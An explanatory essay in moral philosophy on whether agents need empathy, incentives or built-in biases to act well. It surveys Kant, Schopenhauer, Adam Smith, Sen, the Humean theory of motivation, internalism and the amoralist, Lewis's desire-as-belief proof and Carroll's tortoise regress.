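# Acting well from empathy or from moral judgement: whether agents need built-in incentives or biases to do good

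## What is the difference between helping from empathy and helping because it is right?

Moral motivation is the part of moral psychology that deals with why agents do what is right. People may help others because they feel for the person in need, because they want others to think well of them, or because they have concluded that helping is right. In daily life these motives usually occur together, and it rarely matters which one led someone to help. The distinction does matter for whether an agent with no empathy and no wish for approval could still act well simply because it judged that it should. If it could, knowledge might take the place of a built-in drive. Otherwise, every agent that acts well does so because of some incentive or bias it had before it began to reason.

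### Kant's philanthropist

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known example of this difference in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A philanthropist helps people because their troubles touch him. Then he suffers a grief of his own and stops feeling sympathy for others. He can still help people who need it, but he no longer feels any inclination to. He helps anyway, purely from duty. Kant argued that the man's action has genuine moral worth only when he helps from duty in this way. He considered sympathy amiable, but put it "on the same footing with other inclinations".

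The example works like a controlled comparison, in which grief removes the man's sympathy but leaves his means unchanged. If he still gives the same help, sympathy was not necessary for it, and his grief has revealed a motive that sympathy would otherwise hide. Kant used the comparison to say which motive deserves credit. Philosophers still dispute that ranking, but the two motives are separate whether or not he was right about it. Kant nowhere advises anyone to avoid sympathy, as Vilhauer (2024) points out in *Kant on Rational Sympathy*, although the poet Friedrich Schiller mocked the example in verses about a man who fears that he lacks virtue because he enjoys serving his friends.

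The comparison may not fully separate duty from feeling, because Kant's dutiful man does have a feeling, respect for the moral law, which the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) calls the sole moral incentive. Kant's defence is that ordinary sympathy starts with something the senses present, such as a crying child, and then moves the will, whereas respect follows from reason's own verdict. A critic can reply that the philanthropist must have wanted to do his duty all along and that grief left this desire untouched, and the story is compatible with both descriptions.

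The grieving philanthropist may also still have some sympathy. In his lectures, Kant distinguishes frigidity, a lack of any feeling for how others fare, from cold-bloodedness, which is love without overwhelming emotion. Vilhauer suggests that the philanthropist may be cold-blooded rather than frigid. Grief would then have removed only "natural" sympathy, the passive kind that spreads from person to person like an infection, and left "rational" sympathy, in which a person deliberately imagines another's position and lets feelings follow. Natural sympathy can lead people to act wrongly, as in Kant's example of a judge whose sympathy keeps him from passing a just sentence. On Vilhauer's reading, morality requires rational sympathy. He relies on a passage from the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant describes compassion as a drive that nature implanted in people to do what the thought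 of duty alone would not accomplish.

Hildebrand (2023), in *Feeling, cognition, and the eighteenth-century context of Kantian sympathy*, reads the later Kant differently. He argues that sympathy mainly serves to tell us how other people are doing, and that feeling is a useful but dispensable means of finding out. Kant told his readers to seek out sickrooms and debtors' prisons, and Hildebrand thinks the purpose of such visits was to see suffering clearly so that the visitor could do something about it. He also cites Kant's Stoic, who would gladly rescue a friend but, when he finds that he cannot, asks, "What is it to me?" Vilhauer, by contrast, holds that a person who understood others perfectly but felt nothing for them would lack something that duty needs, because taking up another person's aims as one's own requires feeling as well as information.

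### Schopenhauer's reply

Arthur Schopenhauer rejected Kant's account of the grieving man's motive. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) he traced human action to three basic incentives: egoism, which seeks one's own good; malice, which seeks another's harm; and compassion, which seeks another's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry makes a similar division today between self-interest, the wish to harm someone for the sake of harming, and the wish to benefit someone for that person's sake. Schopenhauer argued that only compassion gives an action moral worth. He did not count duty as a basic incentive. He thought that a command has force only when a reward or threat backs it, and that anyone who obeys for the sake of either is an egoist.

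Schopenhauer compared two young men, Caius and Titus, who each plan to murder a rival in love, with no risk of being caught, and then give up the plan. Caius says he stopped because of a principle from moral philosophy, such as that he could not will his maxim as a universal law. Titus says that preparing for the murder made him think about the rival himself for the first time, and he felt sorry for him. Schopenhauer was confident that Titus was the better man. The comparison bears on which man readers admire, but it leaves open whether Caius could have stopped for the reason he gives.

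A less famous remark in the same essay is a bigger problem for Kant. Schopenhauer conceded that nobody feels compassion every time it is called for, and he described principles as a reservoir that stores what compassion has supplied, for use when the feeling is absent. On that account, a real sense of duty moves the philanthropist during his grief, but he would never have had it without years of sympathy beforehand. Kant's example cannot rule this out, because it would need a person who had never felt sympathy, and the philanthropist has only lost his for a time.

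### Smith's earthquake

Adam Smith had earlier described a case in which fellow feeling is present but far too weak to move someone to do good. In the 1761 edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he asked how a humane man in Europe would react if an earthquake swallowed up China and all its inhabitants. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on the futility of human labour, perhaps speculate about the effects on European commerce, and then return to his business or pleasure as if nothing had happened. He would not sleep tonight if he were to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people he had never seen.

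Smith then asked whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger. He thought the world had never produced a villain who could consider it. Yet if the man simply followed his stronger feeling, he would save the finger. According to Smith, "reason, principle, conscience" restrain him. Smith described these as a viewpoint within each person, the impartial spectator, from which he is only one of many people and no better than any other.

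Smith's example is in one respect better evidence than Kant's story, because it doesn't depend on a rare state of mind. Most people feel only weak benevolence towards most of the world. But Smith does not attribute the man's conduct to judgement alone. He describes the motive as "a stronger love", the love of what is honourable and noble and of the superiority of our own characters. A man who spares China because he could not bear to be a villain cares about what he himself is, and that may well be an incentive. The example therefore shows that people with weak benevolence need not behave badly, but not that judgement alone can make up for the weakness.

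### Sen on sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen made a related distinction between sympathy and commitment while attacking the assumption that people always choose whatever serves their own welfare. In his example, a person who learns that others are being tortured shows sympathy if the knowledge makes them sick, and commitment if they feel no worse for knowing it but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

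In a second example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair. When the second asks which one he would have taken, he says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Sen argues that the complaint shows the first boy would not have been acting from sympathy, because then the other boy's pleasure in the large apple would have left him no worse off. He was probably going to follow a rule, and he was angry because the other boy did not.

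Sen called action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because sympathetic people are pleased by others' pleasure and pained by their pain, and so gain from helping. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) specifies that the act must raise both the other person's welfare and the helper's own, and that the helper must be moved by the prospect of their own gain and would otherwise not act. The test for commitment is whether the person would have made the same choice had it not been the best one for their own welfare. A committed person may therefore feel better afterwards, or avoid remorse by doing their duty, provided that neither was the reason for acting. Sen admitted that the answer can be hard to establish, even about oneself.

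Sen's terms only partly match Kant's. Someone who helps out of pure compassion, wanting only the other person's well-being, does not meet Peacock's conditions for sympathy, because her own comfort is not her goal. She counts as committed, as do the dutiful philanthropist and people who act out of loyalty to a class or a community. Sen distinguishes choices that aim at the chooser's own welfare from choices that do not. His distinction does not cover whether a feeling or a judgement motivates the choice.

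### The terms

Writers have used "sympathy" for quite different things, which is part of the difficulty. Hildebrand notes that David Hume understood it roughly as emotional contagion, and Smith as imagining oneself in another person's situation. Present-day writers have more terms available, which a single everyday case can illustrate. In *Moral Psychology*, the philosopher Christian Miller describes Sally, who breaks her leg skiing and spends several days in hospital without a visitor. She texts her friend Franklin, who decides to visit, and they have a good afternoon. Franklin's motive is left open, and the table lists some possibilities.

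| Term | Meaning | Franklin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy | Sharing another's feeling | He reads the text and feels some of her loneliness himself |
| Cognitive empathy | Understanding another's feeling, with or without sharing it | He works out that she wants company and did not like to ask |
| Empathic concern (compassion) | A feeling for someone in need, directed at that person's welfare | He is sorry for her and wants her to have a better day |
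| Personal distress | Discomfort at another's trouble, directed at one's own relief | The thought of her lying there is spoiling his afternoon |
| Social drives | Motives that come from living with others, such as wanting approval or avoiding guilt and shame | He does not want their friends to hear that he stayed at home |
| Moral judgement | An agent's own conclusion that an act is right, wrong or worth doing | He concludes that he ought to visit |
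| Incentive | A drive or reward that makes acting well attractive, apart from the judgement that it is right | He expects to enjoy her gratitude |
| Bias | A built-in tendency that steers what an agent favours before it reasons | He thinks of Sally at once, and never of the stranger in the next bed |

Some of these are easy to confuse. Cognitive empathy by itself does not favour the other person, since a confidence trickster needs it as much as a nurse does. Empathic concern and personal distress may feel alike at first, but they lead to different behaviour when there is an easy way out. Putting his phone in a drawer would give Franklin what he wants if he is distressed, but not if he is concerned, because Sally would still be alone. (Psychologists also call personal distress "empathic distress", and Vilhauer finds much the same contrast in Kant's two kinds of sympathy.) Guilt is hard to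 classify, since people usually feel it over something they already judge to be wrong. A person who helps to avoid guilt has made a moral judgement but needs the threat of a bad feeling to act on it.

An incentive, as used here, attracts the agent to an option. A bias works earlier, affecting which options or people the agent attends to or prefers. It need not be a mistake. For example, parents who wake at their own child's cry but sleep through the cry of a neighbour's child have a bias that is mostly useful.

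Miller illustrates moral judgement with a man who wants famine to end and wants to give to an efficient charity. He compares three charities, finds that one spends heavily on administration and another has a history of corruption, and concludes that he should give to the third. His desires contributed to this reasoning, but philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state the conclusion is. Most regard a moral judgement as a belief, while a minority regard it as a kind of desire. Miller explains the difference by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world and is mistaken if it doesn't, whereas a desire is for the world to match it and can go unfulfilled without being mistaken. If moral judgements are beliefs, it is unclear how a state that is only supposed to describe the world could motivate anyone to act.

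### Outer and inner incentives

People also behave well for pay or from fear of the police, but we learn little about either motive from such cases. A classic thought experiment in Plato's *Republic* removes these external incentives. Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a gold ring on a corpse and discovers that it makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. The shepherd seduces the king's wife, kills the king with her help, and takes over the kingdom. Glaucon argues that anyone with such a ring would do whatever they thought would benefit them.

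Miller treats this as an expression of psychological egoism, the view that everyone's ultimate goal in every action is their own self-interest as they see it. Such an egoist need not be selfish in the ordinary sense, and might do a lot of charity work as a means to personal satisfaction. Altruistic motivation has another person's good as an ultimate goal. It can still be altruistic if the helper enjoys helping, as long as the pleasure is a by-product. Miller compares this pleasure to car exhaust, which a driver produces on the way to somewhere else.

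A man made invisible by the ring of Gyges escapes punishment and loss of reputation, but he can still feel pity and guilt. In Kant's example, grief takes away a man's sympathy, though his neighbours may still praise him for helping. Neither story describes an agent that lacks both kinds of incentive. The dispute is about whether an agent that expects no reward, fears no penalty, and feels neither compassion nor shame would help if it judged that helping was right.

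### Three possible answers

One answer is that moral judgement motivates any agent that knows enough, and that failures to act well come from ignorance or poor reasoning. The philanthropist helps because he sees what he ought to do, and any other mind that saw it as clearly would do the same. On this view, empathy may still be valuable as a source of information or as a shortcut. The view would be false if even one agent understood everything relevant and sincerely judged that it should help, but felt no motivation to do so. Defenders can always reply that such an agent must have missed something, so they need to define "enough" in a way that doesn't simply mean "enough to be motivated".

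Another answer is that moral judgement motivates only some kinds of agent. Something in an agent's makeup or history determines whether its conclusions about right and wrong affect what it does. Ordinary humans may be motivated by such conclusions, while another mind with the same knowledge might reach them and be unmoved. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what the decisive feature is. If it is a standing desire to do whatever is right, the view is hard to tell apart from the view that agents need a drive to do good.

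The remaining answer is that judgement never moves anyone without a prior drive. Schopenhauer held a version of this view with compassion as the drive. The general version is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that an agent always needs a desire that belief did not produce in order to act. On this account, the agent without incentives would judge correctly and do nothing, and Kant's philanthropist helps only because some desire that the story does not mention survived his grief. The theory faces the opposite risk to the claim about knowledge, because it is easy to credit a person with a suitable desire after every good deed. The theory is informative only if there is evidence for the desire other than the deed itself.

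## Can a moral judgement move someone who has no prior desire to act on it?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith reduced the dispute about moral motivation to three claims. Each is plausible on its own, but they do not seem to fit together:

- A moral judgement is a belief about a matter of fact, namely what it is right to do.
- Someone who judges an act to be right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
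- Beliefs alone do not motivate. An agent also needs a desire, and no belief automatically brings one with it.

If moral judgements are beliefs and they reliably motivate, then some beliefs do bring motivation with them, which the Humean theory of motivation denies.

Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, discuss a case that Michael Smith used to show that moral judgements motivate. Smith and a friend are waiting for someone who is collecting for famine relief, and the friend persuades Smith that he should contribute. When the collector knocks, we expect Smith to give. If he doesn't, we assume that he has changed his mind or that his will is weak. We would not expect him to give if the friend had persuaded him only that the charity could use the money.

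The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) entry classifies philosophers by which of the three claims they reject. Non-cognitivists such as Simon Blackburn deny that moral judgements are beliefs, and think that judging an act right consists at least partly in a desire-like attitude. Externalists such as Peter Railton and David Brink deny that moral judgements always motivate, since whether people act on them depends on what else they care about. Anti-Humeans such as Thomas Nagel and John McDowell deny that beliefs can motivate only with a prior desire. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both internalism and the Humean theory. He thinks that a moral belief can motivate by itself, but that exhaustion or serious depression may stop it from doing so. Michael Smith keeps refined versions of all three claims by arguing that reason requires people to have certain desires.

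Non-cognitivists think that an agent with no prior desire to do good could not make a moral judgement in the first place. Most externalists think that it could make one and still do nothing. Judging an act to be right could move the agent to do it only if either the anti-Humeans are right or Michael Smith is.

### Hume's argument and direction of fit

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects, but that neither gives anyone a goal. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and the total would not interest him if he cared nothing about paying. Hume also argued that a belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, whereas a passion such as anger represents nothing, so no discovery can contradict it. He concluded that it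 is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. About twenty years later, Adam Smith credited reason and conscience with stopping a man from sacrificing the people of China to save his finger. On Hume's view, some passion must be stopping him, though it may be a calm one.

Hume thought that people often mistake calm passions, such as kindness to children, for reason, because these passions cause so little disturbance. David Lewis defended Hume with a similar idea in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999). In his example, your philosophy department must choose between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, pleasant and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean will say that a belief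 has moved you against your desires. Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others cold. You felt no enthusiasm for Meane, but you had a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

If any state that moves a person counts as a desire, the Humean theory is true by definition, so most Humeans identify desires by their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the idea in *Intention* (1957) with a man who buys groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has to change the basket, while the detective has to change his list. Desires work like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's. As Suikkanen (2023) points out in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, a person can therefore keep wanting to be in California while knowing that she is not there, but she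 cannot easily keep believing that she is there.

Michael Smith's argument for the Humean theory of motivation starts from the claim that anyone who acts intentionally has a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that persists when the world doesn't match it and that disposes the person to change the world to fit. Such a state is a desire, whatever it feels like, so every intentional action involves a desire.

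Beliefs and desires are not always clearly divided. A bigot keeps his beliefs despite a great deal of evidence against them, and many people stop wanting something once they see they cannot have it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, trace the distinction to Hume's remark that passions copy nothing, and reject the modern attempts to make it precise. Other critics accept the distinction but argue that one state could fit in both directions. Margaret Little suggests that a virtuous person may, in the same state of mind, believe that something ought to happen and want it to happen. This involves no contradiction, because the belief is that it ought to happen and the desire is for it to happen. Humeans can answer that people sometimes keep the belief and lose the desire, which suggests that the two were separate states.

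Michael Smith's argument shows at most that a desire is present whenever someone acts. It does not show that the desire existed before the moral judgement, since a moral belief might have produced it just before the action.

Examples do not easily decide between these possibilities. Shafer-Landau describes a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, finds the work dull, spends a summer as a carpenter, and realises that she loves carpentry. He thinks that a mistaken belief about her desires led her to enrol. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Humean can say that she wanted to please her parents, or wanted the prestige or the pay. Her enrolment fits either account, so we would need to know more about her, such as whether she would still have gone if her parents had disapproved.

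### Desires that begin with reason

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant describes respect as a motive that reason itself produces. People naturally put their own wishes first, and many go further and treat those wishes as a law for everyone, which Kant calls self-conceit. When a person recognises what morality requires of her, this restrains her self-love and strikes down her self-conceit, which is humiliating and painful. But she also comes to respect the moral law, and Kant argues that weakening the resistance to a motive is equivalent to strengthening the motive. Since her judgement causes this respect, the respect cannot be a prior desire that the judgement merely serves.

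This process requires a person who can be humbled. Kant thought that a being without any sensibility could not feel respect, but would not need to, because nothing in it would resist the law. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he added that people are by nature receptive to the thought of duty, that nobody could have a duty to acquire this receptivity, and that someone without any of it would be "morally dead". He also admitted that human reason cannot explain how a law can determine the will directly. So on Kant's account, people do not need a prior desire to do right, but they do need a built-in receptivity to the thought of duty.

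Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) explains moral motivation without appealing to a special feeling. He distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over people, from motivated desires, which people form for a reason. Someone who finds her refrigerator empty may want to go shopping because she is hungry. Nagel accepts that anyone who acts intentionally has a desire to do so, but he thinks a reason sometimes explains both the desire and the action.

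The shopping example still has hunger behind it, so Nagel turns to prudence for a case that does not start with a desire. Suppose a man knows he will be in Rome in six weeks and will have reason to speak Italian there. It seems that he has a reason to start learning now. If reasons depended on present desires, he would have one only if he wanted something today that Italian lessons would serve. He could agree that he was going to need the language and still have no reason to prepare, which Nagel finds absurd. He thinks a prudent person is moved by recognising that the present is only one time among others, and that his future is just as real. Altruism has the same structure. A person who sees herself as only one among many equally real people will recognise that their pain gives her a reason to act, as her own does.

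Humeans can reply that almost everyone has a standing concern for their own future, so prudent people do not show how someone without that concern would act. Some people also foresee their needs accurately and make no preparations. The suggestion that they care less about the future explains why they differ from prudent people. Nagel can call them irrational, but that does not explain the difference. The step from prudence to altruism is even less secure, because a torturer may believe that his victim is as real as he is, and may even enjoy his work for that reason.

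Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) contains a more lifelike example. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and is only vaguely aware of poverty elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung disease and low wages, and whose employers use violence and other illegal means to keep out unions. She is shocked and dismayed. In the discussion afterwards someone proposes a boycott of one company's goods, and Roberta decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets. Darwall argues that we need not suppose she already had a general desire to relieve suffering. She may have acquired her desire to help by becoming aware of the reasons for helping.

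Sinhababu (2008) defends a strong version of the Humean theory in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, and in a later article he gave a different reading of Roberta. He argued that she had always wanted people not to suffer, but that nothing in her surroundings had activated the desire. Desires become more forceful when people vividly imagine their objects. They also direct attention and, when unsatisfied, make people feel bad. We would therefore expect someone who already minded suffering to be dismayed by the film, as Roberta was.

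An advantage of Sinhababu's reading is that he can point to evidence for the desire besides the leafleting. His explanation would be less convincing if Roberta had been just as ready to join the boycott after reading the same facts in a dry report. If the report would have moved her less, Darwall could answer that she learned more from the film because a film conveys more about suffering. In any case, Roberta responds to the workers with strong feeling, so her story doesn't show whether a moral judgement would move someone who felt nothing.

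### The amoralist

Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, though it may be weak and other desires may defeat it. This is a stronger claim than that reason can produce a desire. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, gives an example that makes internalism attractive. Shortly before the polls close, you convince a friend that he morally ought to vote. He thanks you for settling the question and says he is going home to bed. When you ask about voting, he replies that he knows he ought to, but does not see why that should give him any motive. Most people would be baffled, and might doubt that he had really accepted the conclusion.

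Motivation also tends to change when people change their moral judgements. If a woman who protests outside abortion clinics comes to believe that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Externalists can explain this by supposing that most people want to do whatever is right, although Michael Smith objects that a good person would not be moved by such an abstract desire. The close connection between judgement and motivation in ordinary people is therefore compatible with both internalism and externalism. But internalism rules out the possibility of an amoralist, someone who makes a sincere moral judgement and is not moved by it at all.

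Externalists have proposed several possible examples of people whose moral judgements do not move them to act. Bromwich mentions a bully who readily accepts that he should not taunt a classmate, and a mother with postpartum depression who believes that it is wrong to neglect her baby but cannot bring herself to keep to regular feeds. The philosopher Richard Joyce uses the Marquis de Sade's character Eugenie, who had a good upbringing and a sensitive moral sense before two libertines corrupted her. She still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but is now repelled by goodness and attracted to wickedness. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years. She still thinks that she morally ought to do this work, but she feels that she has done enough and has lost all motivation, though she is not depressed or confused.

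Some internalists answer that such people are motivated a little, perhaps too little to notice. This is credible for the mother and less so for Eugenie. R. M. Hare answered that many amoralists use moral words as if in inverted commas. When the bully says that taunting is "wrong", he means only that other people call it wrong. Michael Smith argues that amoralists try to make moral judgements and fail. He compares them to a person blind from birth who has a device that lets her identify the colours of objects. She may apply the word "red" as accurately as anyone, but we can still doubt that she has fully mastered the word.

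Bromwich supports this sort of answer with an example adapted from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he has a theory that they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse under a person's weight. He admits that people have sat on some sofas, but thinks that many of our memories of doing so come from a delusion. He applies the word correctly without understanding what sofas are. Similarly, Bromwich argues, Eugenie's correct use of "good" and "wicked" does not prove that she understands the judgements she is making.

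The example weakens the externalist's case but does not establish internalism, and Bromwich uses it only to show that the cases prove less than externalists think. Albert reveals his misunderstanding by saying strange things about sofas, but an amoralist might say nothing strange about morality, and might even explain it better than most people. If her being unmoved is enough for us to decide that she has misunderstood, no case could count against internalism. Real cases may help. Experiments by Rodrigo Díaz examine the power of moral beliefs to motivate ordinary people, and Adina Roskies has argued that some patients with brain damage are amoralists. But critics can question whether an unmoved patient is making moral judgements, just as they do with Eugenie.

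Other internalists accept a looser connection between moral judgement and motivation. On one version, a judgement can be sincere without motivation as long as related judgements came with motivation in the past, which covers the tired aid worker. On another, it is enough that such judgements motivate people in the speaker's community. A person could then go her whole life unmoved by her moral judgements, as long as she learned to make them among people who were moved by theirs. This makes internalism easier to defend, but it drops the requirement that a person's own judgements motivate her, which is what would matter for a solitary agent without social drives.

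### Judgement in a rational agent

In Michael Smith's version, an agent who judges that it is right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. The depressed mother is not a counterexample to this version, because her illness interferes with her practical reason. Christine Korsgaard defended a related condition in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), arguing that a reason to act must be able to motivate people in so far as they are rational. Rage, grief, distraction or illness may stop it from motivating them. She compared such cases to that of a person who accepts the premises of a good argument but is not convinced by it, which nobody regards as a fault in the argument.

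Michael Smith also tried to explain why a rational agent would be moved. He analysed the belief that an act is right as a belief about what one would want oneself to do if one were fully rational. Suppose a man believes that, if fully rational, he would want himself to help his neighbour, but he has no desire to help. His state of mind is then incoherent by his own standards. A rational person tends to remove incoherence, and he can do so by coming to want what he believes he would want, so he needs no prior desire to help. The analysis assumes that fully rational people would agree in what they wanted, which many philosophers doubt.

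Roskies objects that conditional internalism may be trivial. If being practically rational simply means being motivated to do what one judges best, then rational agents are motivated by their judgements by definition. The view is substantial only if rationality consists in something else, from which the motivation follows. Michael Smith's appeal to coherence meets this requirement better than a bare definition would. But the agent he describes tends to bring its desires into line with its beliefs about what it should want, and we can ask where that tendency comes from.

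### Lewis's proof against desire as belief

Lewis argued that even a perfectly rational agent could not keep its desires in line with its beliefs about what is good. He was arguing against a simple thesis he called "desire as belief". Under this thesis, a rational agent desires something exactly as strongly as it believes that thing to be good. This can be written as V(A) = C(A°), where V(A) is how desirable the agent finds a proposition A, and C(A°) is its credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in A°, the proposition that A is good. Lewis gave a complicated proof in 1988 and a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* (1996).

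A woman might think there is an even chance that her town will open a night shelter and an even chance that opening one would be good. If she regards the two questions as independent, there are four possibilities, each with a credence of 1/4. A friend who knows more then tells her only that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out the possibility that both are false. Under Bayesian updating, the standard rule for learning from evidence, she divides that possibility's credence among the other three in proportion to their existing credences, so each rises to 1/3.

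| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The shelter opens, and opening it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The shelter opens, and opening it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The shelter does not open, but opening it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The shelter does not open, and opening it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that opening the shelter is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. If desire were belief, she should now find opening it more desirable by the same amount. But its desirability depends only on what she expects to be true if the shelter opens. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) sets out the decision theory that Lewis used, in which desirability is an average of the values of the ways the shelter could open, weighted by how likely each is given that it opens. There are two such ways. If we give the good one a value of 1 and the other 0, the average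 before the friend's remark is (1 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/2) = 1/2. Afterwards the two ways are still equally likely, because each has gone from 1/4 to 1/3, so the average is still 1/2.

The friend's remark raised her credence that the shelter's opening would be good, because it eliminated a case in which the shelter does not open. It did not change how desirable the opening is, since that depends only on the cases in which the shelter opens. Lewis concluded that defenders of desire as belief would have to give up either their thesis or Bayesian updating, and he thought they should clearly give up the thesis.

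Huw Price replied in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989) by changing the thesis. He proposed that the strength of an agent's desire for A should match the agent's credence that A is good, on the supposition that A is true, or V(A) = C(A°|A). In the shelter example this credence is 1/2 both before and after the friend speaks, so it still matches the desire. This is also a natural way to think about desire, since we usually decide how much we want something by imagining that it has happened and asking how good that would be.

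Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer to Price. Lewis thought that Price's thesis amounted to a more radical one, that there is a single objective good and every rational agent wants each thing to the degree that it makes this good likely. Any two rational agents with the same evidence and the same initial credences would then have the same desires. Lewis granted that this was anti-Humean, but thought it was the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism and did not try to refute it. Campbell presumes that he thought it had no real chance of being true. Lewis's proof therefore doesn't address the strongest claim about moral knowledge, that it would lead every rational agent to want the same good things.

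Campbell denies that Price's thesis is so radical, because what plays the role of "the good" might differ from one agent to another. He also argues that the table begs the question. He claims that if desire as belief is true, an agent's credence that A is good is already a conditional credence, and learning the friend's news could not make it differ from the desirability of A. Lewis might have replied with his earlier proof that no proposition can always have a credence equal to a given conditional credence, though that proof is controversial.

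Another reply accepts that the simple thesis conflicts with Lewis's assumptions but questions whether those assumptions are justified. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) separate factual propositions ("the shelter will open") from evaluative ones ("opening the shelter would be good"). If the woman learned only that the shelter would open, her credence that this was good would stay at 1/2, and so would the desirability of its opening. Her friend's remark causes trouble because it mixes the two kinds of proposition. Bradley and List prove that desire as belief is consistent for an agent that regards facts and values as independent and learns only facts.

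That result is limited, since people often learn information that mixes facts and values. A doctor may say, for example, that a colleague's patient has either started the treatment or ought to. For such cases Bradley and List recommend giving up Lewis's invariance assumption, that learning something is true never changes how much one desires it. In their example, a decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump will prefer a world in which jumping matters more to being a good athlete. If she learns that she is going to sprint well after all, she may instead prefer one in which sprinting matters more. Once facts and values are correlated in an agent's mind, it is unsurprising that learning a fact changes what the agent desires.

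Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and argue that invariance contradicts the decision theory Lewis used. In that theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. The more certain someone already is that something is true, the less difference hearing it makes, until it makes none. They still reject the simple thesis, because they separately refute every version with only two levels of goodness. A version with degrees of goodness survives, as long as what counts as good can shift with the agent's evidence. Hájek and Pettit had proposed a similar response, in which the meaning of "good" depends partly on the agent's state of mind. Lewis had foreseen this response and thought it too easy, since nothing would then make that goodness objective.

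The technical dispute is also less relevant to motivation than Lewis supposed. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that a Humean can accept desire as belief as a standard of rationality. Under that standard, a rational agent's desires match its beliefs about the good, but the beliefs need not have produced the desires. Someone could meet the standard because she has always wanted whatever she believed to be good. So neither a flawless version of Lewis's proof nor a successful reply to it would show whether a moral judgement can move anyone.

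### Carroll's tortoise

A more general argument, from Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), suggests that no belief could be enough. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not accept the conclusion that follows, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees but still does not draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on without end. A reasoner needs to be disposed to infer conclusions from premises, and another premise cannot provide that disposition.

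Simon Blackburn applied the argument to action in *Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995). Suppose a tortoise believes it ought to help its neighbour but stays where it is. We might persuade it that one ought to do what one ought to do, or that rational animals act on their judgements, and it may still not move. Blackburn concluded that deliberation can't end in a decision without something besides the facts the agent accepts.

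James Dreier showed in 1997 that desires run into the same regress as beliefs. He imagined a woman, Ann, who wants something and knows how to get it, but is not moved to take the means. Giving her a further desire to take the means to her ends would not help, because she would not take the means to that end either. Desires, like beliefs, do not move someone who is not disposed to act on them.

Both sides therefore need a built-in disposition. Humeans need one that leads from a desire, and a belief about how to satisfy it, to an action, while anti-Humeans need another that leads from a moral judgement to a desire or directly to an action. A Humean may say that the anti-Humean's disposition is a desire to do what is right, since it makes the agent change the world to fit its judgement. The disagreement is then partly about what to call the disposition, but whether every agent must have it is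 a more substantial question.

Every agent does seem to need the disposition that Ann lacks. It favours no particular goal, so it isn't a bias, and a creature that never took the means to its ends would hardly be an agent. Dreier gave means-end reasoning a special status for this reason, but he did not think the same argument supported moral principles. A villain can be very good at taking the means to his ends.

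Korsgaard and Michael Smith would reply that an agent who deliberates must be disposed to act on its conclusions about what it has reason to do, because deliberation would otherwise be pointless. If judging an act right involves concluding that there is reason to do it, an agent that can deliberate already has what it needs to act on moral judgements. But Faraci and McPherson distinguish between what someone morally ought to do and what she ought to do, all told. A person may conclude that she ought to wear her favourite shirt because it will make her more confident, even though she has no moral obligation to wear it. Someone else might regard morality as a set of demands that serve other people, and conclude that he morally ought to repay a loan but that, all told, he ought not to. He reliably acts on his conclusions about what he ought to do, all told. For him to act well, moral considerations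 would have to carry weight in those conclusions, and being able to deliberate does not guarantee that they will.

J. David Velleman doubts that all agents must pursue what they regard as good. In *The Guise of the Good* (1992) he complains that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally without seeing some value in it. He thinks philosophers have mistaken one rather bland species of agent for agents in general. If he is right, an agent might act intelligently on its desires without caring whether they are for anything good.

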